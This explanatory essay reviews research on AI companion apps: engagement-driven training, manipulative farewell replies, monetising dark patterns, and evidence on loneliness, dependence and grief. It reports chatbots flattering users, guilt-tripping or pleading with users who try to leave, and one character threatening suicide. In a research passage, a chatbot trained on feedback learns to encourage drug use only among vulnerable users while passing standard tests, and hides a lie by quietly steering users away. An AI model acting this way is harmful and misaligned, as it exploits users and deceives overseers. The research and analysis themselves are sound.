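The twelfth version failed even by Meta's own measure. Engagement depth fell by 2.9%, although the reward model preferred the new version's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations. The new version had also started to overuse emoji. Meta now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning. That rule can reveal when the reward model has stopped predicting engagement, but it doesn't help when the model correctly predicts engagement that is bad for the user. The reply metrics that Nie and colleagues list cover refusals, preachiness,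 formatting and tone, but not clinging or dependence.

### A reward that produced goodbyes

Another Meta experiment is better evidence that a model's behaviour follows its reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the company's general assistant to earn heart reactions. They chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to retention. New users whose rate of heart reactions was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week.

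The team trained three versions that differed only in how much weight hearts carried, and gave each one at least a million real prompts. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with none. It also began to say goodbye for no reason, with the word "bye" appearing in 2.8% of its replies, compared with 2.0% at a moderate weight and 0.72% without the heart reward. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions.

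Hearts are rare, at about one per thousand messages. Per 100,000 replies, the strongest version therefore earned about 28 extra hearts and, as a side effect, produced about 2,080 extra replies containing "bye".

Meta chose hearts, a signal associated with retention, but the resulting model hurried people into ending conversations. This happened because people often send hearts as they leave. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to receive one. The last reply in a conversation therefore often counts as a success under Meta's signal, whereas Chai's continuation label marks it as a failure.

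Han and colleagues' result makes it more plausible that training a model on continuation would produce clinging, although they did not test this. The unwanted behaviour in their study grew with the weight on the reward and reflected a quirk in the data. The number of hearts also rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, the kinds of conversation that companion apps sell.

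### Finding the users who are easiest to manipulate

Averages can hide what happens to a small group. To study this, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, further trained a small Meta model that already had safety training. They used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

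In one experiment, simulated users told a therapy-style chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. At first, every user rewarded encouragement to give in, and the chatbot soon learned to provide it. The researchers then made only 2% of users reward encouragement. Background descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. After training, the chatbot encouraged the vulnerable 2% and gave everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

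In an app with a million users, 2% is 20,000 people, but their treatment would barely change an average across all users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to detect the problem, since the trained model in the 2% setting scored about the same as the original.

Adding safety examples did little to fix the problem, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings in a travel-booking task. But the chatbot began to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

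The experiment had no real users, and the researchers designed the feedback to be exploitable. Real ratings are noisier, and models rarely receive a description of a real person's weaknesses. But a companion that has stored months of someone's confidences may have more information about them than a few lines of background would provide. This kind of targeting is therefore a realistic risk for companion apps, though Williams and colleagues did not test any.

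### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case with real users is the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company initially assessed that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery.

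Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and sided with the users. It completed the release on April 25 and began to reverse it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

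The New York Times later reported on the same decision in an article syndicated by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four employees said that engineers had made many candidate versions and that one, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests, where users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes the Times's finding that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success, and adds that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned against releasing HH. The Times called the model "too eager to keep the conversation going", in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

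Choosing HH was a form of best-of-N selection applied to whole models instead of replies. A company that builds several versions and keeps the one people return to most can end up with a clingier product even if it never trains on an engagement signal. Companion companies can do this with ordinary A/B tests, without building a reward model.

### Other sources of clinging

A companion AI can also be clingy for reasons unrelated to engagement. Irvine and colleagues tuned Chai's 2023 chatbot on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland, and novels contain plenty of lovers who beg each other not to go. A possessive reply from that chatbot might have come from the fiction rather than the reward model.

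Besides such training data, Knox and colleagues list engagement targets, designs that make a character seem to have feelings, and users who choose insecure or controlling characters. They present all of these as hypotheses for others to test.

A persona can have a strong effect if the model follows it closely. Meta cut the share of replies that broke a character's instructions from 26.6% to 5.8% between the second and eighth versions of its model. This is an improvement for nearly everyone, but it would also make a character written to be jealous act that way more consistently.

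A chatbot can also pick up habits from the conversation itself. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from the text that the reward model scored, so that emoji could not raise the score. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emoji per reply over 120 training steps. The researchers concluded that the chatbot was copying its own earlier messages and amplifying the habit. Neediness might spread the same way, starting from one plaintive message early in a conversation or from a user who enjoys the drama.

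These explanations can all be true at once. Fiction might account for the 5% of drafts that are guilt-inducing in the earlier example. A possessive persona might raise that share to 30%, and best-of-4 selection would then show the user a guilt-inducing reply 76% of the time. In such a case, it is more useful to ask how much less clinging there would be if the company removed the engagement reward and changed nothing else than to ask which cause is the real one.

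### Evidence that would separate the causes

Each explanation predicts a different pattern, and a company could test every explanation on its own models. Researchers would send the same goodbye messages to each version of the model and have people count the clinging replies without knowing which version wrote them.

| Suspected cause | What to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
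| Engagement reward | The same chatbot with no reward, a weak one and a strong one | Clinging increases with the strength of the reward |
| Fiction in the training data | The same model before and after tuning on novels, with no engagement reward | Clinging increases after the novels |
| Persona | Neutral and possessive characters on the same model | Neutral characters rarely cling |
| The user's own requests | Conversations with and without an invitation to be jealous | Clinging mostly follows an invitation |

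In 2023, Chai had nearly everything it needed for the first comparison. Its test groups used the same chatbot with and without a reward model, so it only had to compare how the two versions replied to goodbyes. The company also said it had released its models and anonymized conversations. Outsiders could use them to check whether the reward model scores "You always leave when I need you" higher than "Sleep well". The result would apply only to the old system, but it would replace the toy example's central assumption with a measurement.

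The necessary records for current products are private. Chai has not published its present reward or its actual retention rates. Meta does not specify what its depth measure adds up. OpenAI has not released a test that undoes the April changes one at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. Nie and colleagues call the methods of Character.AI and Replika "opaque". Knox and colleagues cite an analysis in which popular companions commonly responded to goodbyes by making users feel guilty or applying similar pressure, but such transcripts cannot be used to determine whether engagement training caused this behavior. The companies' own A/B tests might help determine this if the companies kept the replies along with the retention figures.

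## What companion apps do to hold and charge users

Outsiders can count how often a companion clings to users and measure how they respond, whatever the cause of the behavior. Some tactics prolong conversations, some prompt payments and some make cancelling harder, and they affect a company's income in different ways. For example, a hard-to-find cancellation page can earn another month's fee even if the user never talks to the companion.

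### Answering a goodbye

The best evidence on prolonged conversations comes from Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan Uğuralp. They first checked whether people say goodbye to a chatbot, since it is easier to close the app. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that between 11% and 20% did, depending on the data set, and that on some apps the share passed half after longer conversations. De Freitas points out that a goodbye is useful to a company that earns money from engagement, because the user has said they are leaving but is still there to read a reply.

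The team then audited six commercial apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, which is designed for mental wellbeing. A GPT model played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion and then announcing that it was leaving. The team collected 200 replies to these simulated goodbyes from each app, and two researchers sorted the replies by hand into six tactics.

On PolyBuzz, 59% of replies were manipulative, as were 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish produced none.

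The average for the first five apps, which leaves out Flourish, is 37.4%, or 374 of 1,000 replies. An earlier version of the paper gave 43%, and news reports have used both numbers, but 37.4% matches the published counts. Including Flourish would lower the average to 31%. Leaving out both Flourish and Chai would raise it to 43.4%, which may be how the older figure arose. Each app's own rate is more informative because the average depends so much on which apps are included.

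Chai's low rate is weak evidence against the theory that engagement rewards make companions cling to users. The company is known to have used such a reward, but the researchers reached Chai through a programming interface, which may not use the same reward model as the app. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they picked popular characters at random, so the rates there may partly reflect how people had written those characters. Flourish shows that a companion can let users leave without clinging, but it differs from the other apps in too many ways to show why they don't.

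The table combines the audit with two experiments the team ran afterwards. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.

| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages the user then sent | Seconds the user stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A plain farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| The user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
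| The companion is hurt | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | An offer to show a selfie | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | Grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on with the last topic | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

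### Why people stayed

In the first experiment, whose analysis plan the researchers filed in advance, 1,161 adults chatted for fifteen minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. Each participant then had to send a goodbye message, and the software answered with one of six randomly assigned replies. Participants could then press a button to end the chat or stay for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid for the extra time but didn't tell participants beforehand, so the money gave nobody a reason to stay.

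All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the polite goodbye did. The most effective one hinted at something withheld: "before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who saw it sent another 3.6 messages on average, compared with 0.23 after the polite goodbye. The widely repeated claim that these tactics raise engagement up to fourteenfold comes from this comparison. The difference in time was only 82 seconds, and the multiple is so large mainly because hardly anyone answers a polite goodbye.

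The experiment did not test a non-manipulative reply that invited an answer, such as a friendly question about tomorrow's plans. Some of the effect may therefore come from leaving the conversation open, which any question would do. The participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, whereas someone who needs to catch a train might ignore Jessie's last remark even if it made them curious.

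The researchers asked everyone how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt, and tested whether each feeling statistically accounted for the longer chats. Curiosity explained much of the response to the withheld remark. Anger was associated with more messages and words after all five tactics, but not with more time, which suggests that people stayed only long enough to express their anger to Jessie. Enjoyment explained none of the effects. These explanations are less certain than the effects themselves, because the researchers could randomly assign only the replies, not the feelings, and people reported their feelings after the chat had ended.

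Guilt didn't explain the results either, which is surprising given replies such as "I exist solely for you". But the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and people who have confided in a companion for months may well feel guiltier.

The team also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. About 43% answered politely, including one person who offered to talk again after eight that evening. Others were blunter, and one wrote, "you're going to stop existing lol." If engagement is measured by counting messages, all these people count as engaged, whether they replied out of courtesy, curiosity or annoyance.

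A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared chats of five and fifteen minutes. The withheld remark worked equally well after either. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment at about 57. The tactic therefore doesn't depend on attachment, at least in chats this short. According to Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary written for a university webinar, people who suspected manipulation were less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

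### The cost of pleading

The last column of the table comes from another 1,137 people, who read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. Pleading, pressure and restraint all raised that rating. Pleading and restraint also made people more likely to say that the company deserved a lawsuit. The withheld remark, which kept people longest in the first experiment, had no detectable effect on any of these ratings, although readers recognized it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

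A company that wanted long chats and loyal customers would therefore keep the teasing remark and drop the pleading. The Harvard Gazette quotes De Freitas giving app makers similar advice, to reconsider the tactics or at least use only some of them. Yet pleading and restraint turned up in roughly a third of the manipulative replies in the audit, which is some evidence that nobody had carefully tuned those replies for profit. But established users may find pleading endearing, unlike strangers who read one line of it in a survey. The survey also asked people what they would do with an invented app, and their answers are a poor substitute for cancellation records.

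### Screens that ask for money

The screens around the chat are more useful than the chat itself for seeing how companion apps charge people. Rauh and colleagues audited Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi by recording a scripted tour of each. One researcher signed up, tried the free features, bought some virtual currency and a subscription, and followed the steps to cancel. The researcher also left each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications it sent. The whole team annotated the sign-up stage. For the later stages, two people examined each app's recordings independently and then met to merge their findings.

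They marked a dark pattern wherever the design distorted a user's choices or information for the designer's benefit and at the user's expense, whether or not anyone had intended it. They found 276, of which 87 involved missing, unclear or misleading information, 100 involved skewed choices, and 89 did not fit the existing categories. Totals for the five apps ranged from 50 for Nomi to 63 for Replika.

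Many of these tactics would be familiar from other apps. More than half of the skewed choices made one option more prominent than another, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X. Linky handed out its daily coins on the subscription screen, so users who came for the free coins also saw the prices. All five apps let people start using at least one feature before revealing that it cost money.

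The team separately recorded 171 instances of anthropomorphism, in which the app presented its character as human. In 61 of these the character appeared to have feelings or bodily states such as hunger, and in 46 it seemed able to act in the physical world, for example by going out for coffee. Replika keeps a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away. The language model's output accounted for 84 instances and the designed interface for 67, while the rest were hard to assign. The split matters when assigning responsibility, because someone at the company must have approved a diary screen, but a model can generate a claim of hunger that nobody planned.

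Some designs connect the relationship to spending. Linky, Paradot and Replika give the relationship a level that rises as the user does certain things, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy". In Replika, the companion's avatar stands in the background of the subscription screen and reacts warmly when the user buys it something. This can make a purchase feel like a present to someone the user cares about, and declining feel slightly unkind.

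The annotators could not agree on whether a character's thank-you message after a purchase was a dark pattern. Their disagreement is reasonable, since shopkeepers also thank their customers, and many people who enjoy dressing up a character would not regret the purchase later. The case for calling the message manipulative is stronger when the user is attached to the character and the price is hard to see, as it often is with virtual currency.

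### What 276 dark patterns amount to

The total counts the dark patterns that trained observers noticed and doesn't measure how much any design harmed a user. An unskippable video and a slightly faint "no thanks" button each count once, and an app with more screens has more places for dark patterns to appear. The annotators disagreed about only 23 of the 276, usually over where ordinary marketing becomes manipulation. But they aimed for broad coverage rather than full agreement, so the low number of disagreements is weak evidence that another team would reach a similar total.

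Rauh and colleagues did not run the same script on an ordinary mobile game or dating app, so there is no baseline for judging whether 276 is unusual. Their recordings, made in November 2025, also cover only new users registered as male and looking for female characters, so they would have missed designs that appear only after months of use.

Pandit, Rauh and colleagues (2026), in a policy brief based on the audit, acknowledge that it is hard to confirm how far these designs succeed in manipulating people, but argue that using designs already known to be manipulative is a sufficient sign of intent. The audit's count can't establish intent, because its definition of these designs deliberately leaves intent out. It is hard to think of an innocent purpose for some items, such as the coins on the subscription screen, but carelessness would explain others equally well, such as Paradot raising a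 user's level without explanation.

### A quarrel that ends at a paywall

The conversation itself can also push someone towards paying. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, and 13 of them also shared excerpts from their chats. One woman used BIMOBIMO, an app that gave her a fixed number of free messages a day. When she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would angrily block her and she had to win him back. Making up took so many messages that she often reached the limit and had to pay to continue.

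This is an example of what Chen and Hiniker call a relationship-based deceptive pattern, an interface pattern that "exploit[s] the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interests rather than their own. Such patterns are older than generative AI. They include "confirmshaming", where a pop-up implies that saying no would disappoint someone, and characters in children's apps that nudge a child to do something. Match Group's "someone likes you" teasers relied on a similar impulse. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, Karpas (2026) traces these patterns back to the Tamagotchi, a toy pet that its owner had to care for.

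Unlike most others, these patterns can work on someone who fully understands what is on the screen. A hidden fee stops working once the buyer notices it. The woman on BIMOBIMO still wanted to make up with her boyfriend even though she knew about the message limit and knew that he was software.

The definition is hard to apply because it requires judging what is in the user's own interests. Some people enjoy a stormy romance and would happily pay for the next scene. It is also unclear whether "so that" means the designer must have intended the effect. BIMOBIMO's limit may exist only to cap computing costs, and the jealous boyfriend may have come from romance fiction. Together they would still lead users to pay, even if neither was meant to, and a company watching its revenue might see no reason to separate them.

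Sixteen interviews can show that something happens and, unlike an audit of single replies, how it unfolds, but they can't show how common it is. If one person in a random sample of 16 described a quarrel like this, the true share of users could be anywhere from under 1% to about 30%. This sample also wasn't random. The researchers recruited on Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and approached some people who had already posted about their relationships. Such people are probably more involved with their companions than the average user, and may have had more chances to see them behave badly.

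Six of the 16 used general assistants such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps. One man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better, and he immediately tried to find out what was worrying it. As with Bing, this clingy reply came from a product that isn't mainly sold as a companion.

### Getting in the way of cancelling

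Near the end of their audit, Rauh and colleagues told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character begged them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. The Replika and Linky characters asked why they would do such a thing. HiWaifu's character mildly reproached them, then walked away, and Paradot's sent only a picture of a blank face. The researchers sent one message to each app, so another attempt could have produced different replies.

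Unclear instructions can stop users from cancelling, while a plea like Nomi's does not. The team found a lack of clear information about how to unsubscribe in four of the five apps, all except Nomi. One reviewer on Google's app store complained that Linky's subscriptions could not be cancelled at all. Because Nomi made the most emotional plea, anyone who judged the apps by their chat transcripts alone would probably be wrong about which is the hardest to leave.

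The interviews suggest how emotional pressure affects people who are trying to quit. A Replika user who wanted to delete the app after her exams said the farewell conversation made her second-guess the decision. A Kindroid user kept returning because the animated characters seemed so alive, but he also thought the help with his mental health was worth the $40 he paid. It is hard to tell whether he was trapped, satisfied, or both.

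The worst case involved a Character.AI character that another user had modelled on a mentally ill man from a book. When a woman dating the character tried to break up, it threatened to kill itself. The threat failed to retain her as a customer. Chen and Hiniker report that it left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

### What is known about revenue

None of these researchers measured revenue. The farewell experiments are good evidence that certain replies prolong a single chat, but not every app earns more from a longer chat. On Seewa AI, 3.6 extra messages would use up more than a third of the ten free ones, so the user would reach the paywall sooner, but a subscriber on a flat fee would pay nothing extra. If pleading also annoyed people enough to raise monthly churn from 20% to 25%, the subscriber worth $25 in the earlier example would be worth $20.

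Chai's experiments linked engagement rewards to thirty-day retention, but not to payments or to pleas in particular. The idea that clinging replies lead users to renew their subscriptions is still an assumption.

Payment prompts have a more obvious link to income, since users need a shop to buy coins. Linky's $700,000 in one month is evidence that people do buy them. But it is not known how much the company would lose if it made the decline button bigger or moved the daily coins to another screen, or how a grateful avatar or a relationship level affects spending. The most direct evidence that a relationship tactic led to payment is a single account, from the woman on BIMOBIMO.

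Every subscriber who gives up on cancelling because of obstacles in the process pays for at least one more month. An outside auditor can't see how many people give up, but a company could find out by comparing how many subscribers open the cancellation page with how many finish. It could also test the emotional tactics by giving half of its subscribers a companion that simply says goodnight, then comparing the two groups' renewals after three months.

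## What is known about harm to users

Knox and colleagues define a companion as harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. By this definition, a reply that keeps someone chatting for another minute isn't necessarily harmful. People could end up worse off because they spend too much money, see less of other people, become dependent and distressed, or lose the companion when a company changes it or shuts it down. Large randomized trials have studied dependence and human contact, but none measured spending. Research on losing a companion relies heavily on Reddit posts.

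### Why lonely users prove little

Users of companion AI are often lonely. De Freitas describes a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which 90% were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. Replika might make students lonely, but lonely students might also be more likely to download it (a selection effect).

A companion product can help its users and still look harmful if lonely people are more likely to start using it, which is a selection effect. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and 40% of them start using a companion but only 5% of the others do. The companion has 120 users, 80 of them lonely. If it ends the loneliness of 20 of those 80, half of its users are still lonely, compared with 14% of everyone else. A survey at that point would seem to show that companions cause loneliness.

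Surveys about relationships also can't separate cause from effect. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* surveyed 2,431 American adults aged 18 to 30 and found that 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used chatbots that simulate a romantic partner. Its lead author, Brian Willoughby, told AfroTech that people in poor relationships might be seeking out AI, or that using AI might be weakening their commitment.

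Following the same people over time helps somewhat to separate cause from effect. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, summarizes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and loneliness predicted heavier use. Each could cause the other, but something else, such as a divorce, could also increase both. Random assignment removes this problem because chance decides who uses what.

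### Relief from loneliness

Experiments show that companions can relieve loneliness for a short time. In research by De Freitas and three colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. This seems to have been mainly because they felt heard. Over a week of daily use, each session brought relief, but the benefit did not build up.

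Longer trials have had different results. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues gave nearly 300 first-semester students one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another student, chatting with a highly supportive AI companion, or writing one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026). De Freitas objects that the students who texted had briefly met their partners in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The meetings might explain why texting a person worked so well, but of the two objections, only the lack of memory might explain why the chatbot did no better than a journal.

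In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano had 183 people either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games every day for three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, and four weeks after the trial the word games had proved more habit-forming. A trial of this size could easily miss a small benefit or harm.

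In the most favourable long trial, college students who had a companion app designed for wellness reported better well-being and less loneliness after six weeks than students who had no intervention. De Freitas, who also worked on this trial, reports that the app users felt more connected to their university as well. Some of the benefit may have come simply from taking part in a wellness programme, since the other students were given no alternative activity. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a claim that every companion isolates its users.

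### Less time with other people

The most direct test of whether companions displace human relationships is *Love, Actually?*, a 2026 randomized experiment by Jiaming Jiang and colleagues. Chen and Hiniker cite it as evidence that, for some populations, an AI relationship takes time and energy away from relationships with people. An average across all users can hide harm to one group if others benefit.

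In the best-known trial, researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

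People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialized less, even after the researchers adjusted for starting levels on these measures. The regression coefficients for daily use were 0.03 for loneliness, 0.10 for emotional dependence and −0.05 for socializing. But the participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose best friend moved away in the second week might have gone out less and chatted more, and adjusting for loneliness at the start would not correct for that. Average loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the month, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

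It is also hard to tell from the trial whether a more engaging product is worse. At the same amount of daily use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But the engaging voice also increased daily use, to 6.2 minutes compared with 4.4 for text. A comparison at equal use leaves out any harm that a voice does by increasing use, which is the harm one would expect from a product that rewards engagement.

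Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, slightly less than the half hour that OpenCharacter's developer reported for an average user. Most participants had never used a companion app, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend their evenings with one.

*Living with AI Companions* studied more typical users. It surveyed 1,182 people who used Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were using chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and people with less in-person contact had lower well-being. Use that was one standard deviation higher went with in-person time that was 0.17 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation measures how widely people differ. A change of 0.17 would move an average person from the middle of a group of 100 to about seven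 places lower.)

The second survey measured chatbot use and human contact at the same time, so a shrinking social life could have led to heavier use. Use at the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later. The indirect path, through later use and human contact, was statistically detectable but tiny. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants had dropped out. These results are consistent with chatbot use displacing human contact, but they are weak evidence of how much harm that does.

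### Giving up AI for two weeks

Researchers can also test displacement by taking chatbots away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the gap was 0.16 two weeks after the block ended. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Their mood did not measurably improve, and they spent about as much time working as before.

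These participants were not companion users, and 84% of them used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues instead of asking a chatbot. An AI system can therefore reduce human contact even when users aren't attached to it, it has no persona and it doesn't plead with them to stay. If companion users also turn out to see fewer people, the business model may be only part of the cause.

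The participants knew they were giving up AI and earned a bonus for doing so, which may have influenced how they described their social lives. The dropout rate was higher in the one-day group (26%) than in the two-week group (14%). A similar experiment with companion users would be valuable but harder to interpret, because some might grieve for their companions during the two weeks.

Chatbots may also make time with other people less satisfying. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed personal problems twelve times over three weeks with a chatbot that either agreed with them or stayed neutral. Those with the agreeable chatbot rated their interactions with other people at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but spent just as much time with others. The agreeable chatbot made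 people feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did, which may be why they found human company slightly less satisfying.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 55% wanted to continue with the agreeable one. A company that let users choose would therefore often give them the version that lowered their satisfaction with other people. The drop was small, though, and the researchers had deliberately picked topics where agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship.

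### Wanting more and liking it less

The best evidence on dependence comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They wanted to change how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship while keeping everything else the same. To do this, they found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to traits such as simulated emotion, personal stories and interest in the user. They then added more or less of it as the model wrote:

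new activity = original activity + λ × direction

A λ of 1 made the model very warm, and a λ of −1 made it cold and formal. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

| Outcome | Difference with relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
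| How engaging the conversations were | +7.4 points |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 points |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | No detectable difference |
| Social health, including loneliness | No detectable difference |

The first five rows use scales from 0 to 100. The warm versions lost much of their appeal over the month, going from 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation to only 4 points more by the twentieth. People also became sadder about conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. For about 23% of participants, sadness at endings rose while enjoyment fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. Warm versions produced one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people.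 When people also discussed emotional topics, which is closer to how they use companion apps, the figure was one in 11.

This result links training to attachment more directly than any survey does. Moderate warmth, at a λ of about 0.5, produced the most attachment, while the warmest version put people off, so a company that tuned its product for attachment would probably avoid that version. A company that tests a chatbot on people's first conversations will overestimate how much they will like a warm version later.

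"Dependency" is a strong word for these changes, though. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and people can be sad about an ending and still cope. The average difference in emotional health was almost zero, with a margin of about 0.05 standard deviations either way. That makes a large average harm within a month unlikely, but severe harm to a few people could easily go unnoticed in an average across 2,000. The chatbot also wasn't selling anything, and there was no reason for it to obstruct anyone who wanted to stop.

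In the same trial, letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations mostly made no difference, which is surprising given how many companies charge for memory. A month of short weekday chats may not be long enough for a shared history to matter, and warm versions of the chatbot seemed to remember more even when they had no memory.

### When a companion changes or disappears

Harm from losing a companion is easiest to see after a sudden change. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play, although users could still talk to their companions. De Freitas and colleagues compared Reddit posts from before and after this change, and from before and after OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. Both changes angered users, but Replika's brought more sadness, more language suggesting poor mental health and more posts saying that the companion's personality was gone. People who had described the chatbot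 as a partner were especially likely to write this way.

Around the time the companion app Soulmate shut down, a researcher named Banks collected accounts from 58 users. Many described losing their companion as a death, sometimes a literal one. Users often tried to rebuild the same companion on another platform.

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which AI companions were shut down or changed, and analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments concerning 19 of them. To allow for wider trends, they also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the shutdowns and changes. The response was generally worse when a change removed something central to the relationship or when the company gave users little help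 with the transition.

Do and colleagues selected these events in a way that probably makes changes look worse than they usually are. They included an event only if there was already evidence that users had reacted badly, or if users had lost access to a companion altogether, so the results don't apply to routine updates. The average distress in a forum's posts can also rise because contented users stop posting. The data end two weeks after each change, so they don't show how long the distress lasted.

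Grief alone doesn't prove that people would have been better off without the companion, since people grieve for pets without regretting that they had them. There is a stronger case that the company could have handled the ending better. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people before an immersive AI interaction ended reduced their feelings of loss, especially among those who were more attached.

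Do and colleagues attribute 15 of these 30 changes to safety or regulation and 11 to commercial or organizational reasons. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in late 2025 to protect them, but the loss distressed some of them. A rule that forces a company to remove a harmful feature can therefore hurt the users most attached to it, which is a reason to require notice and support rather than to leave the feature in place.

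### What a single death can establish

Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of immersive romantic conversations on Character.AI. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) mentions his death alongside that of a Belgian man who took his own life after six weeks of growing dependence on a chatbot. These cases have led to lawsuits and new rules, and regulators can reasonably treat them as warnings.

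After a user's suicide, chat records can establish what the companion character said, how it responded to signs of danger and whether the company missed an obvious chance to direct the user to help. They might also show that a better-designed product would have behaved differently. But nobody can observe what the same person would have done without the companion. Knox and colleagues refer cautiously to suicides "allegedly caused in part" by intense relationships with companions. Illness, family trouble and access to lethal means can all contribute to a suicide, and people may turn to a companion because they are already in distress.

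Single cases can't establish an overall rate. Suppose a service has 20 million users, and 10 in every 100,000 people like them die by suicide each year. About 2,000 users would die by suicide each year even if the service had no effect. If it raised or lowered the risk by 5%, there would be 100 more or 100 fewer deaths a year, but no one could tell from the chat records which deaths it had caused or which people it had saved.

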